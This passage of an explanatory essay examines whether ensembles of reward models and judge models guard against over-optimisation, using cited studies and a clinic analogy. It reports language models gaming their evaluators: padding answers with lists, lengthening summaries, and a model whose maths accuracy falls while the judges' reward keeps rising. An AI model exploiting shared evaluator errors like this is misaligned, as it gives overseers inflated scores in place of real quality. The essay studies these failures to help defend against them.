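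In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how far ensembles prevent this. For each network size, they trained five language models from scratch, each with a different random seed and therefore a different sample of text. They then turned each language model into five reward models, again using different seeds. The 25 reward models for a given task were about equally accurate on ordinary data, but they often disagreed about the answers that a search selected. Reward models built from different language models disagreed more than those built from the same one.

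They compared ensembles of five. When the largest of these reward models chose among summaries, the chosen summary beat one from the original language model this often:

| Reward model used to choose | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five with the same original training | 87.3% |
| Five with different original training | 90.0% |

The ensembles in this comparison used the plain average of their members' estimates. Eisenstein and colleagues found that using the lowest member's estimate worked worse overall, although cautious rules did slightly better than averaging for smaller reward models on the summary task.

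The lowest-member rule has another problem with reward models. Many learn from people's choices between two answers to the same question, and those choices show only differences in quality. One model might score two answers 1 and 3, while another scores them 11 and 13. The lowest score then always comes from the first model, for reasons unrelated to quality. Eisenstein and colleagues changed the training to keep scores near zero so that they could be compared across models.

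Even the more varied ensembles did not stop the language models from exploiting shared errors. After training for helpfulness, about 50% of answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the answers people had preferred and the ones they had rejected. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was quality, but became shorter and contained fewer numbers when the goal was factual accuracy. In each case, the individual reward models rewarded the same change. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moved the answers far from the original data, and that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way there.

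Later work found the same limit with other kinds of evaluator. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trains a language model using rewards from other language models that judge its answers. The reward rose more smoothly with several judges than with one. But in both cases, accuracy on school mathematics problems first improved, then fell while the reward kept rising. With several judges, the model had apparently learned to write answers that all of them scored highly.

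Afrin and Shihab estimated how many independent judges an ensemble is really worth. If the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, then J judges reduce the variance of the error as much as

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones would. In one of their tests, four judges were worth about 1.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The figure may understate the judges' independence, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, whose own errors look like errors that all four share.

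They also compared ways to combine five judges on 120 mathematics questions. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each, and the judges' combined score determined which one to select. The number of correct selections was:

| Rule | Correct out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| Plain average | 12 |
| Lowest judge | 13 |
| Average with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| A perfect selector | 44 |

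The differences between the rules are too small to distinguish from chance, so the results don't support the idea that a more pessimistic rule corrects errors the average misses. Using the whole panel instead of one judge raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points, averaged over all five judges (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced how much scores overstated quality. Only 3% of the language model's answers were correct, so these results may not carry over to stronger models.

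### Making the members differ

Developers can add a training term that pushes the members' estimates apart. *Diverse Randomized Value Functions* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) does this for actions outside the records, because the members of a large ensemble may otherwise converge on similar predictions. The paper proves that the spread of the members' estimates gives a suitable penalty for a lower bound, but only for the case where rewards and transitions are linear in known features.

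EDAC, the strongest method in Upadhyay's comparison, also forces its members to differ. It averaged 92.9, while a similar method without this feature averaged 83.5. Enforced diversity can improve results, but the developer chooses how strongly to push the members apart. A wide spread may therefore reflect that setting, and using the spread as a bound assumes that it is at least as large as any error the members share.

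Training an ensemble's members on different data can remove errors that come from a particular sample. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) derives several reward estimates from different parts of a set of human preferences and uses the lowest. It treats these as independent estimates of the true reward, which is reasonable for chance differences between the parts. But if the people who supplied the preferences all favoured confident answers, every part would contain the same bias. The clinic would likewise gain little protection against a new strain by training each model on a different group of last year's patients.

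A margin based on statistical theory doesn't need an ensemble. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) derives a lower confidence bound for the reward that becomes accurate as the amount of data grows. Like other lower confidence bounds, it assumes the relation between answers and rewards stays the same.

### Checking the margin on changed data

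The most direct remedy is to measure the error on cases that have changed. In the antibiotic example, a margin of 0.74 spreads was enough for 95% confidence before the bacterium became resistant, but afterwards it almost always fails. If the clinic had records from an earlier outbreak with the same resistance, it would find that it needed 2.74 spreads. That margin is only reliable if the next change is no worse than the earlier one. It would also make the clinic reject good drugs when nothing has changed.

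*From Curiosity to Caution*, by Yu and colleagues, includes only a limited check of this kind. It tests whether the penalty improved the choice of answers on new sets of questions, but doesn't measure how often the penalised scores were true lower bounds. If the spread is zero for some cases, the margin also needs a fixed part.

The check also requires a reliable measure of the truth. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in this measure can't be distinguished from an error shared by all members, so it makes the margin wider than necessary. They propose using two measures with independent errors. The clinic would calculate the ensemble's error against each and then measure how the two results vary together, which cancels the noise. But such measures are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two learned judges from different families, whose rankings of answers had a correlation of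 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended questions.

If the checker shares the ensemble's errors, the margin will instead be too narrow. Eisenstein and colleagues first judged their results with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences. They found more exploitation when they used a different language model that had not been trained on those preferences.

### Falling back on a safe option

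The clinic can also limit the harm from a bad bound if it has an option with a known loss, such as keeping the patient, but it needs a signal for when to use that option. Upadhyay describes an earlier method that assigns a very large penalty to any situation in which the ensemble's members disagree strongly. This would protect the clinic in unfamiliar cases where its models disagree, but not for the new strain, where they all give 0.01.

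Suppose the clinic discharges patients only when its upper bound on their expected loss is below 4, and this bound is wrong with probability f. The clinic's expected loss is then at most 4 + 96f, by Andrews and Chen's earlier reasoning. That is about 7 if the bound fails 3% of the time, but about 89 if it fails 89% of the time. The clinic therefore still needs a valid bound, unless it chooses the safe option whatever the ensemble predicts.

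Staying close to familiar behaviour is not always safe. Developers often penalise a language model for moving away from its original answers, but Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this doesn't correct the reward model's errors. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that training reasoning models more conservatively on fixed data can lead them to exploit reward models more when they later continue learning online.

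A signal based on unfamiliar patient characteristics could work even when the models agree, but only if the change appears in the records. It would not detect the resistant bacterium until the clinic tested for resistance or saw that patients were no longer recovering. The loss from the safe option must also remain known. In an epidemic that fills every bed, the loss from keeping another patient may be far greater than 4.
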